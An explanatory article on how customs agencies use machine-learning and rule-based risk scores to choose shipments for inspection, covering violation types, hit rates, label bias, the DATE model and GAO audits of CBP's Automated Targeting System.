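# Machine learning risk scores for customs inspection, and whether they capture what inspectors want

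## How customs decides which shipments to inspect

Customs administrations, which collect duties on imported goods and enforce the laws on what may cross a border, open only a small share of the shipments that arrive. For decades they chose which ones to open using officers' judgment and simple rules, such as lists of suspect importers and countries. Many now also use machine learning models, trained on the results of past inspections, to give each new shipment a risk score, a number that ranks it for inspection. Good scores can raise revenue and spare honest traders delays at the port. But an agency can't easily tell whether a score is good, because it learns what was wrong with a shipment mainly by checking it, if it learns at all.

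### One container, from declaration to release

Suppose an American importer buys a container of electrical cable assemblies from a supplier in Vietnam. The customs agency starts work before the ship docks. The carrier sends a list of its cargo, and the importer, or a broker acting for the importer, files a declaration: the form that states what the shipment contains, its value, its origin and the duty owed. The form also carries a tariff code, or HS code, a number from the international Harmonized System that classifies the good and determines its duty rate. Duty is the tax on goods that enter the country, and it is usually a percentage of their value:

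duty = declared value × rate for that tariff code and origin

If the importer declares 10,000 assemblies at $8 each, and the rate for that code from Vietnam is 20 percent, the duty is $16,000. Every term in the calculation depends on what the importer declares. Under the World Customs Organization's *Revised Kyoto Convention*, a treaty that sets standard customs procedures, whoever files the declaration is responsible for its accuracy, and customs then has to decide how far to trust it.

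Customs agencies start by assessing the risk of each shipment. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) combines advance shipping data, law enforcement intelligence and a computer system, the Automated Targeting System, to pick out high-risk shipments before they reach the port, according to a senior CBP official's testimony to Congress, *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* (Sabatino, 2026). Many administrations then assign each declaration to a channel, often named by color: green for immediate release, yellow for a document check, and red for a physical examination. Where the agency uses a risk score, the channel depends on whether the score passes a threshold.

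In a document check, officers compare the declaration with the invoice, the certificate of origin and any permits, without touching the container. A scan produces an X-ray or gamma-ray image of the contents while the container stays closed. In a physical examination, officers open the container, unload some or all of it, count the goods and may take a sample for laboratory testing. A shipment can go through more than one of these, and an odd shape in a scan is a common reason for a physical examination.

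Release means that the importer may take the goods away, not that customs has accepted the declaration as true. If a laboratory test will take time, the Convention directs customs to release the goods before the result arrives, provided the importer has given any security required and no prohibition applies. Article 7 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement similarly requires members to allow release before the final calculation of duty when that calculation is slow. It also requires them to maintain audits after clearance.

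An audit covers the importer's books, records and business systems, and can span years of shipments. CBP completed 465 audits in fiscal year 2025 and collected $235.5 million, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. Desk reviews of the paperwork for individual imports bring in far more. In the first nine months of that fiscal year, they recovered nearly $26 billion, compared with about $163 million from audits, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Customs and Border Protection Ramping Up as Trade Enforcement Pressures Mount* (2025). Much of the unpaid duty CBP recovers therefore comes from reviewing documents.

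### What can be wrong with a shipment

In three of the main violations, the importer lies about a term in the duty calculation. In undervaluation, the importer declares a price below the true one. Declaring $4 per cable assembly instead of $8 cuts the duty on the container from $16,000 to $8,000. An officer who opens the container won't see the violation, because the type and number of cables match the form. Officers detect undervaluation by comparing the declared price with prices for similar goods, and they prove it with payment records.

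Misclassification puts the goods under the wrong tariff code. If a neighboring code carries a 5 percent rate, the importer pays $4,000. Inspecting the goods can help, though two codes may differ only in fiber content or alloy, which a laboratory has to measure. Taggart's *CBP Performance and Accountability Report for Fiscal Year 2015* states that 32 percent of the trade samples that CBP's laboratories tested showed a change in duty rate. Officers take samples mainly when they already suspect a problem, so the figure does not represent imports in general. A wrong code may also be an honest mistake, and the Convention bars substantial penalties for inadvertent errors made without gross negligence.

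Importers may claim a false origin because the same good can face different duty rates depending on where it was made. Suppose the cables came from a Chinese factory and the rate for China is 45 percent. The true duty is $36,000, and a false claim of Vietnamese origin saves the importer $20,000. Transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country, is legal unless traders use it to claim a false origin. Transport Topics' *Rerouted US Imports Avoiding Trump's Tariffs Top $300B* explains that Chinese components count as Vietnamese only after a "substantial transformation" in Vietnam. Real manufacturing there would qualify, but relabeling finished cables would not. The difference is hard to detect at a port because the evidence lies in factory capacity, supplier records and shipping routes, and even a perfect search of the container might find none of it.

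The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of how much trade enters the United States this way, ranging from about $40 billion to $303 billion of goods a year. It cautions that they use different definitions and are not directly comparable. The White House also has a stake in these estimates, since it uses the report to defend its tariffs and argue for more enforcement. The revenue figures that news outlets took from the report are even less certain. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) reported a loss of $19 billion to $34 billion on a mid-range estimate of $75 billion in goods. That range matches $75 billion multiplied by tariff gaps of 25 and 45 percent, which the White House chose as illustrations.

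The best American evidence on trade violations as a whole is old. Using a random sample, U.S. Customs and Border Protection reported that 98.9 percent of imports in fiscal year 2010 were materially compliant with trade law. A year later, the agency reported a compliance rate of 96.7 percent for material discrepancies and estimated that violations had lost it $342 million in duty, or 0.9 percent of collections. The Department of Homeland Security described the program behind such estimates as a source of objective statistical data on compliance. The program's overall rates do not separate undervaluation from misclassification or false origin, and they predate the large tariff increases of 2018 and 2025. Those increases matter because each of these violations saves importers more duty when tariffs are high. Rogelberg (2026), in *'If your tariff was 0%, there's no need to commit fraud'*, quoted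 Ryan Petersen, the head of the logistics company Flexport, making this point about all three.

Prohibited goods, such as drugs and counterfeits, pose a different problem because the declaration may be accurate except for failing to disclose them. Scanners, dogs and physical searches are the natural tools for finding them. In November 2025, officers in Laredo, Texas, found nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine in a truck hauling decorative items. Sabatino reported that more than 17 million large-scale scans of sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025 led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of narcotics. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP also made 57,360 trade seizures that year, 25,079 of which concerned intellectual property. These totals include only what officers caught, so they don't measure how common prohibited goods were among arriving shipments.

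Security threats, such as explosives or radioactive material, are thought to be very rare, but missing even one could be a disaster. Officers look for them with radiation detectors, scans and intelligence. A model trained on past inspections has few or no examples of such threats.

### Why agencies inspect selectively

Customs agencies select which shipments to inspect partly because there are too many to inspect them all. In fiscal year 2022, the United States processed 39.1 million import entries and 33.4 million cargo containers, or more than 90,000 containers a day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Low-Value Shipments, Forced Labor, CTPAT Among Highlights of Annual CBP Trade Report*. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, also says that the growth and complexity of trade require customs administrations to separate low-risk consignments from those that need a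 closer look.

Inspections also cause delays. While officers unpack a container, the importer waits, perishable goods age and the port loses space. Nearly $10 billion in goods enters the United States each day, so even short stops add up if every shipment has to make one. CBP argues for scanning largely because it takes much less time than unloading a container.

Selective inspection is also an international commitment. The World Customs Organization lists minimum necessary control, risk management and audit-based controls among the principles of the Revised Kyoto Convention, which entered into force in February 2006. Once customs has examined the goods or decided not to, it must release them if the papers are in order, the duty is paid or secured, and no offence has been found.

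The Trade Facilitation Agreement entered into force on 22 February 2017, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *The Trade Facilitation Agreement*. Article 7 obliges members to concentrate customs control on high-risk consignments and to speed up the release of low-risk ones. Its suggested criteria for assessing risk include the tariff code, the description of the goods, the country of origin, the country of shipment, the value, the trader's compliance record and the type of transport. These criteria could also serve as inputs to a machine learning model. The article forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination but expressly permits members to select some consignments at random, so an agency may inspect a few shipments purely to learn from them.

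### Inspection rates, hit rates and labels

Two ratios describe the results of this selection. If N shipments arrive, officers inspect n of them and record violations in v of those, the inspection rate is n/N, the share of shipments inspected. The hit rate is v/n, the share of inspected shipments in which officers record a violation. Machine learning papers call the hit rate precision.

Data from Senegal show that inspecting more shipments can catch more infractions but lower the hit rate. In *Risk management systems* (2011), Laporte scored a year of declarations from the two main customs offices in Dakar. Of the 104,697 declarations, 1,105 had a recorded infraction. The simplest score averaged the past infraction rates of three features of each declaration. With a threshold of 0.02, customs would have examined 10,352 declarations and found 983 of the infractions, an inspection rate of 9.9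 percent and a hit rate of 9.5 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raises the inspection rate to 29.3 percent and cuts the hit rate to 3.5 percent, with 20,292 extra examinations to catch 81 more infractions. Laporte tested the score on the same declarations that supplied the infraction rates, so these results overstate how well it would do on new ones. A low hit rate may reflect poor targeting, a high inspection rate, or honest traders. In Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, customs inspected large numbers of containers and frequently recorded offence rates under 3 percent, which Laporte blamed on crude selection rules.

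Official inspection rates are scarce, and they depend on what counts as an inspection. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that CBP scanned about 98 percent of rail cars, 15 percent of arriving commercial trucks and 2 percent of sea containers in fiscal year 2024. These figures don't show how many were opened. CBP planned to expand scanning to 70 percent of commercial vehicles at land ports on the southwest border by the end of fiscal year 2026.

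The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in September 2025 that U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had not clearly defined or reported results for its own measure of the inspection rate. CBP has targets of 100 percent, but as GAO described them in 2026, they apply to cargo that CBP has already designated as high-risk or targeted, so CBP could meet them in full and still leave most containers unopened. For other countries, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* that most customs offices inspect perhaps 1 to 5 percent of imported goods, though this is a rough estimate by researchers, not an official count.

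Inspection rates in the United States were once higher. GAO's *Customs Automation* (1989) found that inspectors had intensively examined 14 percent of the more than 7 million entries that went through an early computerized selection system. The system's risk criteria led to 43.5 percent of those examinations, and random selection led to 4.9 percent. Another 31.9 percent took place because inspectors overrode the computer's recommendation. Inspectors found discrepancies more often in these examinations than in those selected any other way, evidently because experienced officers noticed things that the criteria missed.

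Each inspection produces a label, a recorded result that a model can learn from. Kim and colleagues use two labels for each inspected item: whether it was fraudulent, and how much extra revenue the inspection brought in. Only the inspected items, with their labels, join the training data for the next round of selection. In the Dakar data, Laporte marked each declaration with a recorded infraction as 1 and every other declaration as 0, so a 0 could mean that officers had inspected the goods and found them in order, that they had missed an infraction, or that nobody had inspected the goods.

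For most shipments that cross the border, the customs agency has only a declaration, some shipping data and perhaps a scan. The declaration is written by the party with the most to gain from a false one. This limits what the agency can know about shipments it doesn't open. Inspecting every shipment perfectly would solve some of the problems with risk scores but not others, so it helps to ask of each problem whether it would remain.

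## How a machine-learned risk score is built

A risk score is a number that a formula computes from what customs knows about a shipment before officers inspect it. If x stands for that information, the score is s(x). The agency ranks shipments for inspection by score, highest first. Only the order matters, so doubling every score would leave the same shipments at the top. The formula may be a list of points that an expert chose by hand, or a model with thousands of parameters fitted to past inspections.

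### Scores, probabilities and decisions

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability of fraud, but often it isn't one. If it were, about one in five of the shipments scored 0.2 would turn out to be fraudulent. *Higher Precision, Faster Deployment* (2025), a preprint about a fraud model trained on artificial customs data, contains a clear example of the difference. Its code labels the model's output a probability and flags shipments that score above about 0.52, yet only 22 percent of the flagged shipments were fraudulent. The gap arises because the code gives extra weight to fraudulent records in training, so that the model doesn't neglect them for being rare. With a weight of w, a well-fitted model turns a true probability p into

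score = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If 7 percent of shipments are fraudulent and each is counted about 13 times to balance the honest ones, a score of 0.52 corresponds to a true probability of roughly 8 percent. The weighting doesn't change how shipments rank, but an officer who read 0.52 as "more likely than not" would greatly overestimate the chance of fraud.

Some scores are not based on recorded fraud. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) rates trade by how unusual it looks, without using inspection results, and proposes the rating as a first filter for expert review.

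Expected revenue is the probability of fraud multiplied by the extra duty customs would collect if it found the fraud. If a container of cables has a 5 percent chance of fraud and customs would collect $20,000 by finding it, the expected revenue is $1,000. A shipment of clothing with a 40 percent chance of fraud and $500 in extra duty has an expected revenue of $200. An agency would open the clothing first if it ranked shipments by probability, but the cables first if it ranked them by expected revenue.

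To turn a score into a decision, an agency needs a cutoff. If the score is a true probability p, a missed fraud costs A and a needless inspection costs B, then inspecting is worthwhile when pA is greater than (1 − p)B, or

p > B / (A + B)

The cutoff is 0.5 when a missed fraud and a needless inspection cost the same. It falls to 0.1 if a missed fraud costs nine times as much. Zhou's *Data mining in customs risk detection with cost-sensitive classification* (2019) varied this cost ratio between 1 and 9 for a model of Chinese declarations. As the ratio rose, the model selected more shipments and its hit rate fell. Zhou suggests a much higher ratio for drugs than for routine screening.

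At many agencies, officers have time to inspect only some shipments, so they start with the highest-scoring ones and continue until time runs out. Other information can also override the ranking. Dutch Customs says in the Algorithm Register's *Customs* entry that its algorithms determine which consignments to check "together with other signals."

### What goes into the score

Most of the inputs come straight from the declaration. The table below lists the inputs that Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) used in *DATE* to build a fraud model from Nigerian customs records.

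| Field | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Importer | Identity, and a flag for a high rate of past violations |
| Broker | A flag for a high rate of past violations |
| Tariff code | The code, and a flag for a high rate of past violations |
| Country of origin | A flag for a high rate of past violations |
| Quantity, gross weight and declared value | Value per item and value per kilogram |
| Declared taxes | Taxes per item, and taxes as a share of value |
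| Value with and without freight and insurance | The ratio of the two |
| Date | Day, week and month of the year |

Ratios can reveal a false declaration that no single field would. Suppose the 10,000 cable assemblies from Vietnam weigh 4,000 kilograms. At their true price of $8 each, they are worth $20 per kilogram. If the importer declares $4 each, the value drops to $10 per kilogram, and the model can compare that with the values of other cables under the same tariff code without anyone opening the container. Zhou's Chinese data also include the company's industry, credit class and registration date.

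To flag past violations, Kim, Tsai and colleagues divided each importer's fraudulent imports by its total imports and ranked importers by the result. They gave importers above the 90th percentile a risk indicator of 1 and the rest 0. They built similar indicators for brokers, tariff codes and countries of origin. In an early test with a simpler model, the records of importers and tariff codes were the most important inputs.

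An importer's recorded violations depend partly on how often officers have inspected its shipments. Suppose two importers each bring in 100 shipments, 10 of them fraudulent. Officers inspect 50 of the first importer's shipments and 5 of the second's, choosing at random and catching every fraud they open. On average they record 5 violations for the first importer and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks ten times as risky. Dividing violations by inspections would correct this example, but the rates would still be misleading if officers had picked one importer's most suspicious shipments and the other's at random. With only 5 inspections, the second importer's rate would also depend heavily on chance.

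Earlier selections therefore shape the model through both the labels it learns from and the features it uses to score new shipments. Deleting doubtful labels from the training data won't help if the importer's risk indicator is still calculated from them. Inspecting every shipment perfectly would remove this distortion, because each importer's record would contain all its violations. Nigeria inspected nearly all shipments, so the flaw matters less in the DATE data than it would in data from an agency that opens 2 percent of containers.

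The 2025 preprint instead drops the importer's identity to keep the model from memorizing individual companies. This also removes information from a company's record that the model could legitimately use, and the preprint recommends adding importer history back in future work.

### From weighted rules to boosted trees

Under the blacklists that Laporte describes, any declaration naming a listed country of origin went to inspection, even if the importer was well known and reliable. Weighted rules allow for degrees of risk. An analyst might assign 40 points for an unusually low price, 30 for a first-time importer and 20 for a risky route, and send any shipment with at least 60 points to inspection. Officers can easily understand such a score, but someone has to guess the weights and revise them as trade changes.

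Laporte based his Dakar scores on the past share of declarations with an infraction, calculated for each importer, freight agent, tariff code, origin, country of shipment and customs procedure. His simplest scores used the three features that Senegalese officers considered most important. Suppose the three shares for a new declaration are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01. A plain average gives a score of 0.043. Laporte's weighted average gives 0.058 if the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 apply to the shares in that order. Taking the highest share gives 0.10.

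He then let regression choose the weights. A logit model, for instance, multiplies each share by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁f₁ + … + b₆f₆))

Here the f's are the six infraction shares, and the computer picks a and the b's to fit past results as closely as possible. Logit is the more principled method, but it did worse. The weighted average caught 90.0 percent of infractions by selecting 9.2 percent of declarations, while logit caught 82.6 percent by selecting 11.9 percent. Laporte blamed logit's weaker result on the quality of the data and the rarity of infractions. The gap also depends on the inspection rate, since both methods caught about 40 percent of infractions when each selected a little over 1 percent of declarations. *Designing a new methodology for customs risk models* (Hoffman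 and colleagues, 2019) later extended Laporte's approach with a way to measure how much each input contributes and to choose the best set.

All these formulas are limited because each input moves the score in the same direction whatever the other inputs are. A low price per kilogram might be normal for one tariff code and suspicious for another, and a decision tree can capture this. It sorts shipments by a series of questions, such as whether the value per kilogram is below $12 and then whether the importer is new. At each step, the training algorithm picks the question that best separates fraudulent shipments from honest ones. Each path ends in a leaf, and a new shipment gets its score from the past shipments that reached the same leaf.

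A single tree is crude, so boosting combines many, training each new one to focus on the earlier trees' mistakes. Zhou tested both approaches on 30,000 inspected declarations, 17 percent of them false, and held back 30 percent of the records for testing. One tree caught 775 of the 1,575 false declarations in the test set, with 187 false alarms. Ten boosted trees caught 1,120, with 79 false alarms. Officers can follow the rules of one tree, but Zhou warns that boosting produces several sets of rules that may be too complicated to interpret. The results cover only shipments that customs had already chosen to inspect. Zhou left out the rest because a shipment released without inspection might be fraudulent, whereas Laporte had counted every such declaration as clean.

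Gradient boosting, the version most common in customs research, builds trees in sequence and adds up their outputs. Each tree corrects part of the error left by the previous ones. DATE and its simpler successor are both based on XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program.

### Measuring a score at a fixed inspection rate

Researchers usually judge a score by the shipments it would select if officers could inspect only the top n percent. Precision at n percent, or the hit rate, is the share of those shipments that are fraudulent. Recall is the share of all fraudulent shipments that the selection catches. Revenue at n percent is the extra duty recovered from the selected shipments, as a share of what inspecting every shipment would recover.

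Precision is hard to compare across countries because it depends on how much fraud there is to find. In a study of active learning, which deals with choosing the most useful cases to label, Kim and colleagues give an example with a 10 percent inspection rate and a 2 percent fraud rate. Out of 1,000 shipments, officers can inspect 100, and 20 are fraudulent. Even a perfect selector would find only 20 frauds in 100 inspections, a precision of 0.2. A model that finds 18 has a precision of 0.18, which sounds poor, but dividing by the best possible value gives

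normalized precision = 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9

The model has caught 90 percent of the fraud, so normalized precision equals recall here. The two differ when fraudulent shipments outnumber inspections, because even a perfect selector must then miss some.

Normalized revenue is likewise the revenue from the model's selection divided by the revenue from a perfect selector's at the same inspection rate. In the example, a perfect selector catches every fraud and recovers all the missing duty, so its revenue score is 1. At a 1 percent inspection rate, it could open only 10 of the 20 fraudulent shipments and would choose the 10 with the most missing duty. If those 10 accounted for 80 percent of all the missing duty and the model's selection recovered 60 percent of the total, normalized revenue would be 0.75.

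Researchers can calculate the perfect selector's result only if they know the truth about every shipment. Kim and colleagues could do so because their three African datasets came from countries that inspected nearly everything. For an agency that inspects few shipments, they suggest calculating the measures only on goods with known results. That can show how well a model ranks the shipments officers chose to inspect, but not how much fraud it misses among the rest.

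### How DATE works

DATE stands for Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding. Kim, Tsai and colleagues built it with the World Customs Organization and the Nigeria Customs Service to predict whether a shipment is fraudulent and how much extra revenue an inspection would raise.

The model starts with 100 gradient-boosted trees, each up to four questions deep. Each shipment lands in one leaf of every tree, and each leaf represents a combination of conditions, such as a gross weight over 100 kilograms and a quantity over 5. The cable shipment might land in one leaf for cheap goods under a risky tariff code, and in another for heavy cargo with low taxes. DATE keeps the 100 combinations separate, whereas ordinary boosting would add up one number from each tree. It represents each combination by a list of 16 numbers, called an embedding. During training, it adjusts these numbers so that combinations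 with similar implications get similar embeddings.

DATE then applies attention, a technique for letting a model give more weight to some pieces of information than to others. A first round updates each combination's embedding in light of the other 99. A low price might matter more, for example, alongside a leaf for importers with bad records. A second round considers who is importing what. From the importer's embedding, the tariff code's embedding and the combination's own, the model computes a relevance value a for each combination, and converts these into weights that add up to 1:

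weight of combination i = e^aᵢ / (e^a₁ + … + e^a₁₀₀)

The weighted sum of the 100 embeddings summarizes the shipment. The World Customs Organization's *WCO BACUDA experts develop and share a neural network model* (2020) compares this to the head of a targeting center receiving reports from 100 analysts and giving more weight to those who specialize in the shipment's importer and goods.

Finally, DATE joins the summary to the embeddings of the importer and the tariff code and feeds the result into two outputs. One gives a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the other an amount of revenue. Training minimizes the errors of both at once:

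total error = fraud error + 10 × revenue error + a penalty for large parameters

The fraud error is cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. The revenue error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual revenue. The researchers chose the factor of 10, and a different value would shift the balance between catching fraud and recovering revenue.

### What DATE achieved in 2020

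The researchers had about 1.9 million Nigerian import records from 2013 to 2017. They trained the model on the first four years, setting aside the last month of that period for tuning, and tested it on 276,440 records from 2017, of which 2.24 percent were fraudulent. The records covered only declarations of a single type of good and left out goods that smugglers never declared.

DATE was compared with six alternatives. Two simply ranked shipments, one by declared value and the other by the importer's past fraud rate. A third, an isolation forest, learned only from clean shipments and flagged any new shipment that looked unusual. The other three were XGBoost, XGBoost's leaves combined with logistic regression, and TEM, an earlier model that also applied attention to trees.

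| Ranking method | Precision at 1% | Revenue at 1% | Revenue at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value | 2.8% | 15.2% | 51.0% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11.4% | 4.4% | 30.3% |
| Isolation forest | 5.6% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| XGBoost | 90.0% | 24.6% | 66.9% |
| XGBoost with logistic regression | 91.0% | 27.2% | 73.8% |
| TEM | 88.7% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| DATE, fraud output | 92.7% | 45.0% | 89.0% |
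| DATE, revenue output | 82.3% | 49.3% | 89.2% |

DATE's abstract reports 92.7 percent precision and 49.3 percent of revenue recovered when 1 percent of shipments are inspected. These figures come from different rankings, so an agency couldn't get both from the same inspections. Ranking by the fraud output gives higher precision, while ranking by the revenue output recovers more money.

In the table, ordinary XGBoost already reached 90 percent precision, and DATE added less than 3 percentage points. DATE's gain in revenue was much larger, from 24.6 percent to 45.0 percent, even with the fraud output. That 45.0 percent fell to 35.1 percent when the researchers removed the revenue task from training, and to 27.9 percent when they removed the importer and tariff code embeddings. Both components therefore helped the model find the frauds that cost the most.

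A flaw in the data makes all these results less certain. For each fraudulent shipment, Nigeria's system held both the importer's original figures and the figures customs had corrected after inspection. Because of a technical fault, the researchers could get only the corrected ones. The model therefore learned from values and taxes that would not be available when customs chose which shipments to inspect. Fraudulent shipments had average values 66 percent higher than typical shipments, at least partly because officers had raised those values.

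The researchers tried to undo the officers' corrections by multiplying the values and taxes of fraudulent shipments by 0.6, or by random numbers around 0.6. Precision at 1 percent stayed above 92 percent, while revenue at 5 percent fell from 84 percent to about 77 percent. They took this as evidence that DATE was robust. But multiplying value and tax by the same number doesn't change the ratio of tax to value, which is one of the model's inputs, so traces of the corrections could have survived. The problem came from how the agency's system supplied its records, so full inspection didn't prevent it. A fair test needs the declaration as the importer first filed it, and the researchers planned such a test for their live pilot in Nigeria.

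### What has followed DATE

Many customs agencies found DATE too hard to run, telling the World Customs Organization that it required complex programming and a powerful graphics processor. In June 2022 the organization released LITE DATE, a simplified version that drops the revenue prediction and uses XGBoost alone. The organization's *An analytic model for fraud detection and advanced online course* (2022) reports that LITE DATE had a recall of 79.9 percent and a precision of 20.8 percent on artificial declarations, about 7 percent of which were fraudulent.

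From these figures one can work out how many shipments LITE DATE would send to inspection:

inspection rate = recall × fraud rate / precision = 0.799 × 0.07 / 0.208 ≈ 27 percent

That would mean far fewer inspections for a country that inspects everything. An agency that can inspect only 5 percent would have to use a much higher cutoff, and the announced results don't show how precise the model would be at that cutoff.

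LITE DATE is still the fraud model that the World Customs Organization teaches. Officers practiced with it in Mexico in May 2026 and in Madagascar that June, according to the organization's *National Workshop on Data Analytics and Technology-Driven Risk Management for Mexico Customs* (2026) and *The National Workshop on Data Analytics for Madagascar Customs* (2026). The training doesn't mean that either country uses the model to select shipments.

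The model in the 2025 preprint was meant to improve on LITE DATE, and it also used XGBoost and artificial data. Precision rose from 20.8 to 22.0 percent, while recall fell from 79.9 to 79.0 percent. Some of the gain in precision may come from a stricter cutoff, since selecting fewer shipments usually raises precision and lowers recall. The code also chooses the cutoff using the same records it uses to measure performance, which tends to inflate the result. The preprint describes the model as ready for operational use, but a test on artificial declarations can't establish that.

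Other researchers have changed what the models learn from. The DATE team later studied how repeated retraining affects a model, and *GraphFC* (2023) addresses the shortage of labels. *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* combines machine learning with a comparison of import records and trading partners' export records.

Language models can also assess declarations, since they can read them as text. The IMF's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Compliance Risk Analysis* (2025) gives technical guidance on using such models in tax and customs work. *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few* (2023) tested several by listing a declaration's fields in a prompt and asking whether it was fraudulent. The models returned an answer without a probability, so the researchers could not calculate precision at a fixed inspection rate. A yes or no answer is also not enough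 for selecting shipments, because if a model flags 400 and officers can open only 100, they still need a ranking. A developer could ask the model to rate each shipment from 0 to 100, but a rating of 80 would not by itself mean an 80 percent chance of fraud.

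## Risk scoring at US Customs and Border Protection

CBP gives every sea shipment bound for the United States a risk score. The score that auditors have studied most closely adds up weighted rules instead of using a model trained on past inspections. CBP uses it to identify terrorist threats, not unpaid duty. CBP has since added machine learning to its targeting, and the White House wants a much larger system for catching false claims of origin. But the public evidence on accuracy mostly concerns the older rules.

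### From cargo selectivity to the Automated Targeting System

The early computerized system that GAO audited in 1989 flagged entries that came from first-time importers, met its risk criteria, or were selected at random. First-time importers accounted for 23.2 percent of intensive examinations. GAO found that the system's recommendations led to only a third of the 4,481 major commercial seizures over 15 months.

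CBP's predecessor, the Customs Service, introduced the Automated Targeting System (ATS) in 1999. Its data improved after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Since 2002, carriers have generally had to send their cargo lists 24 hours before loading a ship at a foreign port. A 2009 rule added ten items from the importer, such as the country of origin, and two from the carrier, which show where each container sits on the ship and how it has moved. ATS combines these into one record per shipment and compares it with intelligence and law enforcement data.

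The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees CBP, says the patterns that ATS looks for come from officers' experience, analysis of suspicious trends, law enforcement cases and raw intelligence. People therefore choose what counts as suspicious.

### How the rules add up

GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) examined one set of ATS rules, the maritime national security weight set. Some of its rules check for general warning signs, such as a suspicious relationship between two items in a shipment's record. Others check for a specific entry that intelligence has linked to a threat, and CBP can change these rules quickly. Each rule has a weight, and a shipment's score is the sum of the weights of the rules that detect a risk. GAO's public reports omit the weights.

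CBP sorts the totals into low, medium and high risk. Shipments with invalid information or links to suspected terrorists are more likely to score high. Those from members of CBP's trusted trader program, who agree to meet its security standards, are more likely to score low. A score can change as new data arrive. Importers may file their entry documents several days after the ship docks, so a shipment can cross the high-risk threshold after it has left the port.

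### What officers do with a score

CBP requires its targeting officers to review the data for every medium-risk and high-risk shipment, and to hold each high-risk shipment for examination unless they can justify a waiver. An officer can ask a manager to approve a waiver if, for example, a shipper's apparent match to a terrorist watch list turns out to be a different company with a similar name.

At all six targeting units GAO visited for the 2012 audit, officers said they treated the score as a starting point and decided after further research. They searched the web, business records, and visa and passport data. An officer might clear a medium-risk shipment after tracing its score to a clerical error, or pick a low-risk one that resembled a recent seizure. Five of the six units reviewed every shipment, whatever its score. Officers at one unit worried that more automation would make less use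 of their knowledge of local cargo.

CBP's scanning goals also affect which shipments it selects. In fiscal year 2008, CBP missed its target for the share of sea containers scanned, partly because new rules had marked fewer shipments as high risk. It planned to make up the difference by having officers choose more shipments themselves. In fiscal year 2011, it scanned 4.13 percent of containers, above its goal of 3.80 percent.

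### What GAO found in 2012

CBP judges the weight set by two rates, both calculated only from shipments it examined. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of shipments with a threat that were scored as high risk. The false positive rate is the same share for shipments without a threat.

From summer 2011 to spring 2012, the true positive rate was 6.3 percent. In other words, 93.7 percent of the shipments in which officers found a potential threat had scored as medium or low risk. The false positive rate was 3.6 percent. If ATS had assigned high scores at random, the two rates would have been about equal. Instead, high scores were more common among shipments with a threat by a factor of

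6.3 / 3.6 = 1.75

If 1 in 1,000 examined shipments held a threat, then about 1.7 in 1,000 of the high-risk ones would have held one.

These figures could overstate or understate the score's performance. They leave out threats in low-scoring containers that nobody examined, so the weight set probably caught an even smaller share of all threats. But officers often chose low-scoring shipments because something else looked wrong. This would overrepresent threats the score had missed in the sample, and make the score look worse at telling dangerous shipments from harmless ones than it was.

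It was also hard to define a "threat" because CBP had never found a terrorist weapon in a cargo container. A consulting firm had to substitute shipments with materials or behavior thought to resemble those of a terrorist shipment. CBP acknowledged that measures based on this substitute might not reflect how well the weight set identified real threats. Perfect inspection of every container would show how many of these shipments the score missed, but if no container held a terrorist weapon, CBP would still have no real cases to check the substitute against. By May 2007, CBP had also run about 26,000 mock shipments through ATS. These tests could show whether the rules responded as intended, but not whether real terrorists would ship goods that way.

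GAO mainly criticized CBP for changing the weight set without checking whether the new version was better. CBP designed five alternatives for its 2011 update and chose between two of them. It estimated how many shipments each would mark as high risk, and so how much work officers would have, but could not show that its choice was more accurate than the old version. It then waited 18 months to measure the new version's performance. The new version had a true positive rate of 6.3 percent, compared with about 20 percent for the old one, but CBP had calculated the two rates differently, so GAO could not tell whether performance had fallen. CBP also had no performance target, so nobody could say whether 6.3 percent was low enough to require a change.

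In May 2015, CBP adopted procedures that require managers to compare any proposed weight set with the current one. CBP also set a performance target and must review the weight set if it misses the target two quarters in a row. GAO then closed both of its recommendations as implemented, but its account of the changes doesn't include the target or any new results.

### What was wrong with the records

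GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2015) looked at what happened after a shipment scored as high risk. About 11.6 million sea shipments arrived each year from fiscal year 2009 through 2013, and fewer than 1 percent scored as high risk. CBP's data showed that officers had examined the vast majority of these, but GAO found the data unreliable.

GAO checked 40 shipments that CBP's data listed as waived. Officers had waived 28 of them, examined 3 without recording it, and done neither for 2. The other 7 were not high-risk arrivals. GAO also checked 40 shipments listed as neither examined nor waived, and only 2 were listed correctly. Officers had examined or waived 12, but the records were faulty or ATS had failed to link them to the shipments. The remaining 26 had never arrived or were not high risk on arrival. GAO didn't choose these shipments at random, so the error rates don't apply to all of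 CBP's data.

These errors matter for machine learning because a model can't learn from an examination that nobody recorded. Inspecting every shipment would not solve this problem unless officers also recorded every result correctly.

CBP listed standard reasons for waiving an examination but didn't define them, so targeting units made up their own definitions. Two units could therefore treat similar shipments differently.

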